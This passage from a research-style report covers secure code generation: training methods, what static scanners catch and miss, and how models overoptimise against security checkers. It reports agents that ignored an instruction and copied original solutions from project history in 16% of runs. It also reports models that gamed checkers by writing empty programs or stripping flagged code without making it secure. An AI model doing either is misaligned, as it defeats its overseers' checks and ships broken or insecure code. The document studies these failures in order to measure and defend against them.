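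The detector makes mistakes. On four test collections, it found 81% of vulnerable programs on average, with a precision of 59%. The original program is also an unreliable standard, because the untrained models' programs often failed their tests. If the original doesn't work, the reward encourages the model to preserve it anyway.

In experiments that removed one term at a time, dropping the detector term lowered the effective safety rate, which combines security and function, by 2.6 points, as expected. Dropping the length term lowered it by 2.3 points because security got worse, although function improved slightly. Wu, Du and colleagues suspect that the length term helps the model search for small repairs near its original program. Dropping the similarity score lowered function by 5.6 points but raised security by 2, leaving the effective safety rate half a point higher. The similarity score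 therefore protects function but brings no overall benefit by this combined measure.

SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 10% relative to the untrained models. It made progress by avoiding the losses of earlier methods, but the trained models still reach only roughly a third of the maximum score.

On short tasks, switching to a stronger model can bring much larger gains. Kadam found that three leading closed models wrote secure, working code on 73% to 75% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 45% to 49% for three weaker open models. The experiments with SecCoderX and its predecessors do not explain that advantage, because they used small open models and provide no evidence about how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the models that chose the safe YAML parser.

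### Training on attacks that run

Attacking a program tests its security better than reading its code does, but few projects have tests that carry out such attacks. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates these tests automatically.

AuraForge starts from a vulnerability that the developers of a real project have fixed. It removes the affected feature and writes a request to rebuild it, without any hint about security. A language model then writes the security tests from an attacker's point of view. It states an effect that must never happen, lists different ways to cause it, and checks that none succeeds. AuraForge keeps a set of tests only if at least one of them fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. This produced 679 tasks from 344 projects, covering 177 CWE types in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

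For about half of the tasks, the project's developers had written security tests, so Wang and colleagues could compare these with the generated tests. They applied both sets to 2,450 working solutions by coding agents. Both caught about 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the generated tests. Developers tend to test for the particular repair they made. If their repair redirects an unauthorised visitor to another page, for example, the test may accept only a redirect, although refusing the request is just as secure. In 33 tasks, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution, leaving none for a model to learn from.

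The researchers had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempt the tasks with security reminders or hints, and kept the attempts that passed both functional and security tests. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, to imitate those attempts. Averaged over two sets of new tasks, the small model's code passed functional tests 19.7 percentage points more often, and passed both functional and security tests 6.2 points more often. Training on attempts selected with human-written tests gave gains of 14.9 and 4.4 points.

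The percentages conceal how few tasks are involved.

| Working and secure | Python, 186 tasks | JavaScript and TypeScript, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0 |
| Trained with human-written tests | 9 | 5 |
| Trained with generated tests | 11 | 7 |

The advantage of the generated tests is four tasks out of 268. They also made about twice as many training tasks available, so even if the difference is real, the extra training data may explain it. The better reasons to use generated tests are that they reject fewer secure solutions and that nobody has to write them by hand.

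Much of the gain in security was also a gain in ordinary programming skill. On the Python tasks, where the model had been writing very little code that worked, the share of its working code that was secure rose from about 16% to 21%. In this case, at least, training improved security without making the code less functional.

While preparing the tasks, Wang and colleagues found that agents often cheat. They tested 26 combinations of agent and model on similar tasks, and told the agents not to look up the original solution but left them access to the project's history and the internet. In 16% of 5,174 runs, the agent found the original solution and used it anyway. One model did so in 40% of its runs. Most of the agents that cheated searched the project's history, and some found a copy of the software among the installed packages.

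A model trained on such runs would learn to look for answers rather than write secure code. AuraForge therefore deletes the history and the copies and blocks commands that reach the internet. These measures outside the model replaced a written rule, which had not been enough.

### Lessons in an instruction file

Most companies cannot retrain the model behind a commercial coding agent, but they can give the agent a file of standing instructions. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) investigates how to write one that improves security.

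Researchers first tested whether agents learn from correction. When three agents, all running on the same open model, saw the security test their code had failed, they repaired the code in 86% of cases. In a later session, they made the same type of mistake on new tasks 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure, so the correction had almost no lasting effect.

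Giving the agents 218 published principles of secure coding didn't measurably help either. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand, including where it applies and what to check, lowered the rate to 16.7%.

PRECEPT automates that restatement. It begins with a library of published principles and runs the agent on training tasks. For each failure, it determines whether a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict, and drafts a correction. It keeps the correction only if new runs suggest it helps, and discards it if the agent produces working code clearly less often than it did without the library.

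On short Python tasks not used in this process, the joint pass rate rose from 37–42% to 48–51%, depending on the agent. Nearly all of the remaining failures were code that did not work. At least 97% of the working code was secure, up from about 80%. The lessons also carried over to a different model, and developers can read and edit them, unlike a model's parameters.

On larger tasks from real projects, the joint pass rate was 6.9% with or without the library. Guo and colleagues examined 30 tasks in which the code worked but was insecure, and about half of them required knowledge of how the project handles security. In 10 of the 30, the agent never opened the library, and in most of the others it did not return to the library after it started editing. With only 48 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But a file of general lessons does not solve the problem of unstated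 policies, which all the leading models failed to handle in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

### Constraints during generation

Training and instructions make a model more likely to write secure code. Constrained generation is meant to rule out certain kinds of insecure code by restricting what the model can write as it generates.

Livshits argues that only constraints of this sort can offer a guarantee. The usual alternative is to have one AI system check or attack code written by another, but the checker cannot explore every path through a large program, and serious vulnerabilities often lie on the rarest paths, such as the handling of an unusual error. An attacker with more patience or a better model, perhaps one released next year, may find a vulnerability that the checker missed. Mathematical proof avoids these problems, but it usually requires a person to confirm what the program is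 supposed to do, and developers who accept an agent's changes unread are unlikely to do that carefully.

Livshits therefore proposes strict rules for the code generator, such as a bounds check on every array access. Such rules are hard to apply to most language models because they write from beginning to end, and a half-finished program that has not yet cleaned its input may still do so further down. Diffusion models produce a whole program at once, so software could check the rules against complete code. Most security fixes are also only a line or two long, so enforcing the rules during generation looks feasible.

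A generator that inserts a bounds check at every array access does guarantee that a class of memory errors can't occur, no matter how flawed the model's code is or how capable the attacker. This would be valuable, since even on memory safety the models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark succeeded only about a third of the time.

The proposal is much weaker where the rule is hard to state, because even a short repair can depend on knowledge that no general rule contains. In the LocalAI task, the missing check is simple to write once someone has decided that users may read only the models folder. Guo and colleagues describe a similar case in Jinja, a program for generating web pages. The agent followed the standard rule and made the values of page attributes safe, but the vulnerability was in the attributes' names. A generator that strictly enforced the standard rule would not have prevented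 it.

Strict rules can also damage working code, as when the models in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment removed a network setting that the specification required.

The closest thing to a test of the proposal is CodeGuard+, a 2024 method that steers a model's choice of words toward code that satisfies given security constraints. In their comparison, Dai and colleagues gave it a considerable advantage by choosing its constraints after seeing which flaws scanners had found in each model's unconstrained code. On one set of tasks, it increased the amount of code that both worked and raised no alerts for two models and reduced it for two others. In one example, it left only a program's import lines and the name of a function.

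CodeGuard+ works with models that write code from beginning to end, so its failures don't rule out better results with diffusion models. But they show that a security constraint is not enough by itself, because an empty program can satisfy it. A generator would also need to enforce what the program is supposed to do, and someone would have to specify that. Livshits sees the same difficulty in mathematical proof.

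## What do static scanners catch in AI-written code, and what do they miss?

Several of the training methods above relied on a scanner to pick examples, compute a reward or grade the result. Companies use the same tools to check code before they ship it. Scanners look for flaws in two main ways, and how far a clean scan can be trusted depends on which one the scanner uses.

Suppose a website has a page that looks up customers by name, and an agent writes this Python code for it:

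```python
1  name = request.args.get("name")
2  query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
3  cursor.execute(query)
```

Line 1 reads the name from the visitor's request, line 2 puts it into a database query, and line 3 runs the query. This is SQL injection, because a visitor who enters database instructions instead of a name can change what the query does. The usual repair is to hand the name to the database separately, so that the database treats it as data:

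```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

### Matching patterns

Bandit, a free scanner for Python, turns the file into a syntax tree, a structure that records, for example, that line 2 joins two pieces of text and a variable. It then checks each part of the tree against its rules. Its SQL injection rule, *B608*, matches text that resembles an SQL statement and that the program builds from pieces. Line 2 matches, so Bandit raises an alert with low confidence. The confidence would be medium if the agent had built the text inside the call that runs the query. The repaired version doesn't build the query from pieces, so Bandit raises no alert.

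The rule doesn't check where the name came from. If line 1 set it to a fixed value chosen by the programmer, the code would be harmless, but Bandit would raise the same alert.

Semgrep's basic rules also match patterns, and each rule looks like the code it describes. The SnakeYAML rule, for example, might have missed Kimi-K3's parser because the agent wrote the call in a slightly different form.

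### Following the data

CodeQL converts the program into a database that records how values move between variables and functions. A security rule is a query on that database, and it depends on three lists. Sources are places where outside data enters, sinks are operations that are dangerous with such data, and sanitisers are steps that make it safe.

Line 1 of the example is a source, so CodeQL treats the name as untrusted. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) uses almost the same line to illustrate a source. The query on line 2 contains the name, so it becomes untrusted too. Line 3 passes the query to a sink with no sanitiser on the way, so CodeQL reports the path from the request to the database. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* describes the rule that produces this alert. If the name were a fixed value, there would be no source and no alert.

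Semgrep can also do this in its *taint mode*, where rules list sources, sanitisers and sinks, so the choice of tool does not always determine which of the two methods is used.

Scanners that follow data through a program avoid some false alarms, but they miss flaws when their list of recognised sources is incomplete. Dai and colleagues describe a generated function that receives the name of a shell script and runs it. CodeQL raised no alert, probably because the function stood alone, with no web request or other recognised source supplying the name. Whether the code was vulnerable is also debatable, since the task was to run whichever script the user provided.

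Many tests of AI-written code use short functions like this one, which may be why CodeQL found so little in Dai and colleagues' study. On one set of programs, CodeQL rated 98.8% secure, Bandit 74.8% and a third scanner, Bearer, 65.4%. Dai and colleagues then checked about 40 programs from another set by hand and found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL had caught two of the 21, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Bearer also raised six false alarms, Bandit two and CodeQL none.

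### A missing permission check

Now suppose the agent writes a page that shows a customer's invoice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

Anyone who changes the number in the web address can read another customer's invoice, because the code never checks who is asking. Each line is ordinary, so a pattern has no suspicious text to match. The number comes from outside, but the page is meant to look up invoices by number, and the lookup can handle the number safely. The flaw is a missing check, which the same code wouldn't need for a public product catalogue.

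*SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) explains why existing tools struggle with flaws that consist of a missing step. Bandit examines each part of the syntax tree in isolation, so it cannot detect that a step is missing. Pysa, Facebook's data-flow scanner, looks only for paths from sources to sinks, so it cannot report that a desirable path is absent.

A company could write its own rule requiring every function that serves invoices to call an ownership check. A scanner could then check for that call, but a person would first have to decide on the policy and which functions it covers. Whether code has an information exposure flaw often depends on this kind of decision, and the leading models almost never avoided such flaws on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

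Server-side request forgery, the other area where the models are very weak, is a partial exception. A scanner can detect that a user's input determines which address the server contacts. But the LocalAI function was meant to fetch any address a user gave it, so an alert would have identified the right line but not which addresses to refuse.

### Matching totals and wrong verdicts

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners with human judgement on 1,080 programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code each time. Each task targeted one type of flaw. One reviewer checked every program for that flaw, a second checked one program per task, and the two agreed closely.

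| | Reviewers | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programs rated secure | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Recall | | 54% | 34% |
| Precision | | 52% | 67% |

Semgrep's total in the first row is close to correct because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. About 420 of the programs were insecure, and a recall of 54% means that Semgrep missed roughly 195 of them. It also flagged roughly 205 secure programs. CodeQL missed about 280 insecure programs and raised only about 70 false alarms, so its total made the code look safer than it was.

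Firouzi and Ghafari state that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the recall and precision in the table, which imply about 63% and 68%. With either set of figures, neither scanner matched the labels much more often than a scanner that never raised an alert, which would have matched 61% of them because 61% of the programs were secure.

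Flagged programs were more likely to be insecure. Overall, 39% of the programs were insecure, compared with 52% of those Semgrep flagged and 76% of those both scanners flagged. But adding CodeQL to Semgrep would have caught few more insecure programs. CodeQL caught 34% of the insecure programs, and 30% were caught by both scanners. Together they would have caught about 58%.

In one example, GPT-4o wrote code meant to redirect visitors only to a company's own site, but its check on the address was too weak. Neither scanner flagged the code, and GPT-4o often presented it as secure. When the researchers mentioned the general risk of unsafe redirects, the model found the remaining problems and fixed them.

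These results should affect how people read other studies of secure code generation. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine that leading software engineering venues published in 2025, and eight used static analysers. If a study reports only the share of programs that raised no alert, that figure can look plausible even when the analyser misjudged many of the programs.

Another audit had more favourable results. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that a human expert checked alerts on a sample of AI-generated projects and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be correct. The expert considered both whether the flagged code matched the definition of the flaw and whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. Because the audit covered only alerts, it provides no information about flaws the scanners missed.

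### Recall depends on the tasks

Lunghi and colleagues show how far a scanner's results can vary with the code it checks. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs by three models for three sets of Python tasks:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks aimed at common types of flaw, many of which have no recognisable pattern in the code. Security tests decide which programs are secure.
- The BaxBench subset has 84 web applications, and the researchers run attacks against each one.
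- RiskyPy has 73 tasks whose creators kept only those where a scanner had flagged a model's solution. A language model judges security.

The table covers programs that worked. It leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, because only 12 of its applications did.

| Tasks | Model | Insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
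| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

Recall ranged from about 4% to 94%, so it makes little sense to quote a single figure for a scanner. On SecEvalPlus, fixing everything the scanners flagged would still have left more than 94% of the insecure programs untouched. The high recall on RiskyPy mostly reflects how its creators chose the tasks.

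The scanners' precision was usually close to the overall share of insecure programs. On SecEvalPlus, 81.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's working programs were insecure, so a precision of 80% there would be no better than picking programs at random. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's 75% is better than chance, but it is based on only about a dozen flagged programs.

The BaxBench recall is probably too high, because any alert on an insecure program counts as a catch, even if it concerns something other than the flaw the attack exploited. The most frequent alert on these tasks was about a network setting that the specification required, so some catches were probably accidental.

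The RiskyPy labels are also uncertain. Two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. The judging model agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Whether a program is secure can be a matter of opinion, which limits how well any scanner can score.

### Feeding alerts back to the model

A scanner can still be useful if the model is given guidance on how to fix the code it flags. Steering, the main method of Lunghi and colleagues, is the line-by-line rollback described earlier, with Semgrep as the scanner. Along with each warning, the prompt includes a recommended fix that another model wrote in advance for the Semgrep rule that was triggered. If the same alert returns, the software deletes the whole program, because an early choice, such as which library to import, may be the cause. It allows at most five such rollbacks.

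The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, next to two methods that revise finished programs. FDSP gives the model Bandit's report and has it try several repairs. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own code without a scanner.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× | 1× |
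| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× |

Steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 11.9 percentage points, even though more programs broke. Self-Refine did nearly as well without a scanner, which means much of the improvement did not depend on Semgrep's security rules. Steering's advantage was that it used fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. It was slower because the software had to run Semgrep and restart the model repeatedly, but a program still took only about 20 seconds.

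The gain did not extend to the other models or tasks. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any form of feedback. On BaxBench, Steering cut DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's joint pass rate from 38.9% to 28.6%, and its small gain on SecEvalPlus could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is how much code a repair has to change. One Semgrep rule requires a safer XML parser, which usually means replacing one library with another. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash fixed 30 of the 99 programs in which this rule interrupted it, and broke two. Another rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and removing it often means rewriting the surrounding program. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash fixed 21 of 33 programs and broke none, whereas Qwen2.5-72B fixed two of 63 and broke 23. Qwen2.5-72B did little better overall than the 14-billion-parameter model in its family, so size alone does not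 explain the difference.

Feedback was also much better at removing alerts than at removing vulnerabilities. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's RiskyPy programs that worked and raised no alert rose by 47 points, about four times the rise in the share that worked and were secure. Four methods that used a scanner's reports were tested on three models. They produced significantly more working, alert-free programs in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. A company that measured its scanner's benefit by counting the scanner's own alerts would badly overestimate it.

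The worst results came from the network setting on BaxBench. Each application runs in a container and needs this setting to accept connections from outside it. Semgrep warns about the setting because in other circumstances it can expose a server that should be private. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. The server then accepted connections only from inside its own container, so neither users nor attackers could reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that an attack compromised fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this drop is misleading because many applications had stopped working.

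Developers tend to ignore false alarms, but a model that acts on one can break a working program. Models don't always act on alerts. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept requests to user-supplied addresses in 53.4% of the cases where Semgrep flagged them, and many of those tasks called for such requests. Still, Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out conflicting alerts before the model receives them, because a written instruction was unreliable.

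A second model could filter the scanner's alerts. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews each alert alongside the code. On 2,740 Java test cases, it cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and lowered recall by 3.1%. The test cases are artificial, so the result does not show how well the system would recognise an alert that conflicts with a real specification.

### Custom rules and commercial scanners

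Lunghi and colleagues used a standard set of Semgrep rules without tuning them, and CodeQL was too slow to run after every line. A well-configured scanner might do better. The best evidence on this comes from code that people wrote.

Marquer and colleagues collected 108 real vulnerabilities from 82 Python packages. With its default rules, Semgrep had a recall of 29% and a precision of 21% on the full set. A developer with a background in static analysis then wrote rules for a varied sample of 38 of the vulnerabilities. With those rules, Semgrep had a recall of 72% and a precision of 57% on the sample.

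Custom rules clearly help, but a company should expect Semgrep to catch less than 72% of the flaws in new code, because the developer who wrote the rules knew the vulnerabilities in advance and wrote one rule for each. Writing these rules and those for three other scanners took three months. The scoring was also lenient, because Semgrep got credit for alerts anywhere in the vulnerable code. When Marquer and colleagues required the alert to point to the right line, recall with the default rules was only 3%.

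In a test by its developers, the SAGA scanner found all 108 vulnerabilities with one false alarm. A person must mark which functions and variables matter for security. This takes a few minutes for someone who already understands the vulnerability, but nobody yet understands a flaw that hasn't been discovered.

Paying for a scanner doesn't necessarily raise recall either. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications containing 676 known flaws. With default settings, the commercial scanner Snyk Code found 16.7% of the flaws, Semgrep 17.5% and the free edition of SonarQube 6.5%. Even on SQL injection, a well-known type of flaw, the rule-based scanners had a recall of only 32%.

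Pellew and Raza work for a company that sells a competing scanner, which came first in their ranking, so their choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Their labels also count missing logins as flaws in teaching applications that never had logins, and this type of flaw puts rule-based tools at a disadvantage. They have published the labels and the scanners' output, so others can check the scoring.

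Commercial scanners share the basic limits of free ones. *vEcho* (2026) says both depend on predefined rules, which lag behind when projects adopt new frameworks. *Memoir* (2026), which discusses the commercial tools Checkmarx and Fortify alongside CodeQL and Semgrep, cites studies in which false-positive rates often exceed 50% on real projects, and says no existing tool combines high coverage with few false alarms.

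Some configuration is still worth the effort. The security company Trail of Bits tells Semgrep users to add rule sets from outside the official collection, because these catch flaws that the official rules miss. It also recommends the paid version, which follows data between files and which it says finds about 250% more true positives. That number comes from working instructions rather than an experiment, but the reasoning is sound, because in a larger project the request and the database query are often in different files, and a scanner that reads one file at a time cannot connect them.

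### Speed, secrets and known-bad libraries

Despite their low recall, scanners are fast enough to run on every change. In Marquer and colleagues' tests on 108 vulnerabilities, Bandit took 79 seconds in total, and Semgrep took about 24 seconds per vulnerability. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports 30 to 90 seconds per file for small language models on a local server, with many false alarms. Scanners that trace how data moves through a program can be much slower than those that match patterns. Pysa took more than four hours on the same 108 vulnerabilities, mainly because its default settings made it analyse every installed library too.

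Scanners should also produce the same alerts when the version, rules and code are the same, so a team can tell whether a repair removed one. By contrast, two of the three models Lunghi and colleagues tested gave varying answers even at the setting meant to eliminate randomness. However, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) notes that a new version of a scanner can give wildly different results, so teams should record which version they used.

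Rules work best on flaws that have a fixed form and do not depend on the program's purpose, such as passwords and access keys written directly into the code. A secret scanner searches files, and often the project's history, for text in the format of a known type of key or for long strings that look random. It does not need the specification, because a live key almost never belongs in source code. Pellew and Raza name such secrets as an area where rule-based scanners can still compete with language models, although recall was low there too. An ordinary word used as a password is harder to detect because it has no distinctive format.

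Dependency scanning checks the libraries a project uses rather than the code the agent writes. The scanner reads the project's list of libraries and versions and looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities. Comparing names and version numbers is fast and requires little judgement. The scanner cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, and a basic version check does not show whether the project uses the vulnerable part of a library.

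The US vulnerability database lists SnakeYAML's unsafe default parser, so a scan of all the project's libraries, including those already installed, could have flagged the old version before Kimi-K3 wrote its YAML importer. The same warning would have appeared for Claude Fable 5's importer, which used the safe parser, because the scan checks library versions rather than how the code uses them.

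## What happens when a model is optimised against a security checker?

In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, models that received scanner alerts often removed the alerts without making the code safer. This is called proxy overoptimisation, in which a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

A security checker can grade code during training as well as after it, so optimising a model against one affects both enforcement inside the model and external scanning. If a developer trains a model on a scanner's results, the model learns to write code that the scanner accepts. A clean result from that scanner is then weaker evidence that the code is secure.

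### How the score and the code come apart

Several training methods combine a reward for working code with a reward for secure code:

r = (1 − λ) · r_func + λ · r_sec

r_func is the share of functional tests the program passes, r_sec is the checker's verdict (1 for secure, 0 for insecure), and λ sets how much security counts. The table applies the formula with λ = 0.5 to four invented programs.

| Program | Tests passed | Checker's verdict | Reward |
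|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a flaw that the checker recognises | 90% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Contains the same flaw in a form the checker misses | 90% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Flaw repaired, but the repair breaks a feature | 80% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Empty file | 0% | 1 | 0.50 |

Training therefore favours the second program, which is still vulnerable, over the third, which is secure. This happens even if the model has no intention to deceive, as long as it occasionally produces both programs.

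The empty file also scores higher than the first program, a shortcut much like the one PurpCode's models found. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw it too in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. When they rewarded only clean results from a checker, their model wrote empty programs or only comments. Functional tests make that shortcut less rewarding, as does the length term in Wu, Du and colleagues' SecCoderX. Neither helps with the second program, which works and has a normal length.

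A security reward can also fail by giving every program the same score. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used Bandit to grade solutions to programming-contest problems. In a pilot with 20 problems per model, Bandit raised no alerts, so every program got the full security reward. Contest problems mostly involve reading numbers and printing an answer, which leaves little room for the flaws Bandit detects. In their earlier comparison of three untrained models, the one with the highest share of alert-free programs (99.7%) was also the worst at programming, and only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python.

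### Two checkers that read code

Yao and colleagues later developed REAL, a method that rewards a model for passing functional tests and for satisfying a static analyser they built. Like CodeQL, the analyser traces data from outside the program to dangerous operations, but they designed it to miss fewer vulnerabilities, accepting more false alarms. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 164 new tasks.

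| Reward used in training | Works | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Functional tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

Leaving security out of the reward can make a model's code less secure. On a second set of tasks, about database queries, training on functional tests alone reduced the share of programs with no detected flaw from 88.2% to 5.9%.

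The same analyser gave the reward and measured security, which weakens these results. Yao and colleagues tried security tests as an alternative reward and concluded that the model learned more from the analyser. But they again measured security with the analyser, which favours the model trained on it. However, the analyser-trained model's code also worked more often (75.6% against 63.4%), a difference that the choice of security measure can't explain.

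*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written rules with a trained model. To train it, the team split programs into short blocks and labelled each one secure or vulnerable, using static analysers, human annotations and comparisons of vulnerable code with its repair. They left out two datasets in which the vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as the secure ones, because the model could have learned to judge by length. The model scores each block as it is added to the program, from −1 for vulnerable to 1 for secure, and the lowest-scoring blocks count most towards the overall score.

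SecCodePRM, from Yu and colleagues, correctly classified 96.8% of one collection of vulnerable programs and their repairs, and 72% of another. They used it to detect flaws and choose between candidate programs, and suggested it as a training reward without testing that in their main experiments. High accuracy on a fixed collection doesn't guarantee a good reward, because training pushes a model toward code unlike anything in the collection. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found this problem with models that score ordinary text. Twenty-five scoring models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data gave increasingly different scores to the output of a model trained to score well on one of them.

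### FALCON separates attacking from judging

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, by Tue Le, Doseok Jang and colleagues, introduces FALCON, a checker that judges code by what it does when it runs instead of how it reads.

One language model, the attacker, writes probes, which are short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. The probes don't include the correct result. A sandbox runs each probe and records a trace, including returned values, errors and attempts to run commands. A separate verifier then checks the trace for anything the program should not have done.

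Suppose a function is supposed to open files in only one folder. A probe can place a marked file somewhere else and try to open it through the function. If the mark appears in the function's output, the function is vulnerable, however safe its code looks. Rewording the code won't change the result unless it changes the function's behaviour.

The attacker can also produce false evidence, such as a script that opens the marked file itself and then reports a leak. FALCON discards probes that do this or that replace the function they are supposed to test. In trials on large projects, it discarded 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

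The verifier first looks for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 hand-written rules, each describing the visible effect of some kind of attack. Finally, a language model judges any traces still unresolved. If no valid probe remains, FALCON reports that it has no evidence, rather than calling the program secure.

### Judging code and judging traces

Le and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks in five programming languages, to compare ways of judging code. They used the benchmark's test inputs, for which the right verdict is known.

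| Judge | What it reads | Recall | Secure cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, all three stages (GPT-5-mini) | Trace | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.7% |
| FALCON without a language model | Trace | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trace | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Trace | 76.5% | 19.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Code | 70.1% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
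| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trace | 71.0% | 3.5% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 67.2% |
| CodeQL | Code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |

All three language models judged traces more accurately than code, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Judging code requires considering every possible run, while a trace records only one. Judging code also cost two to four times as much because the models wrote longer answers. But FALCON's rules reached 97.5% accuracy without a language model, so most of its accuracy comes from running the program and specifying what to look for.

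The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models that read code. A trace covers only one input, so a model reading the whole program may notice a real flaw that this input doesn't trigger, and the benchmark would count that finding as a mistake.

The table also doesn't measure the ability to find attacks, because the benchmark supplied them. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, one probe per task exposed an apparent violation in 20.2% of tasks, and 10 to 20 probes did so in 40.3%. A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, never exceeded 16.8%. FALCON's "secure" label means only that none of the attacks it tried succeeded.

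### Five rounds of repair

Code can be optimised against a checker without training the model. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write solutions to the CWEval tasks and revise them for up to five rounds with feedback from one of four checkers. They then graded the programs with held-out tests, which neither the model nor the checker had seen. For each checker, the table compares the rise in the share of programs it marked as secure with the rise in the share that passed the held-out tests of both function and security.

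| Checker | Gain the checker reported | Gain on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Tests written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the joint pass rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, a gain of 30 tasks out of 119. The gain with CodeQL was small, though slightly larger than CodeQL reported. It was small because CodeQL detected few of the flaws and so gave the model little to repair, not because the model overoptimised against it.

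The model reading the code had an effect, but its gains and losses across languages cancelled out. Between the first and fifth rounds, the number of successful programs rose from 16 to 22 out of 25 in Python, while it fell by four in C++ and by two in Go. These counts are small, but they suggest that such a reviewer may be useful in some languages and harmful in others.

The model-written tests came from the same kind of attacker that FALCON uses, but this one also had to predict the correct output. If it predicts the wrong output, the coding model gets feedback to change correct code, and if it treats the program's current behaviour as correct, a vulnerable program passes. FALCON avoids both errors because its attacker doesn't predict the output. The 1.7-point loss amounts to only two tasks, so it is safer to conclude that these tests had no benefit than that they did harm.

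FALCON's advantage shrank on larger projects. On SusVibes, the Python benchmark for coding agents, it raised the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three coding agents.

### FALCON as a training reward

Le and colleagues then used the reward formula above, with λ = 0.5, to train two small Qwen2.5-Coder models. They varied only the security part of the reward. When they combined two checkers, r_sec was the average of their scores. They trained each model on 655 tasks. The table shows each model's joint pass rate on 164 other tasks, graded by the benchmark's own functional and security tests.

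| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
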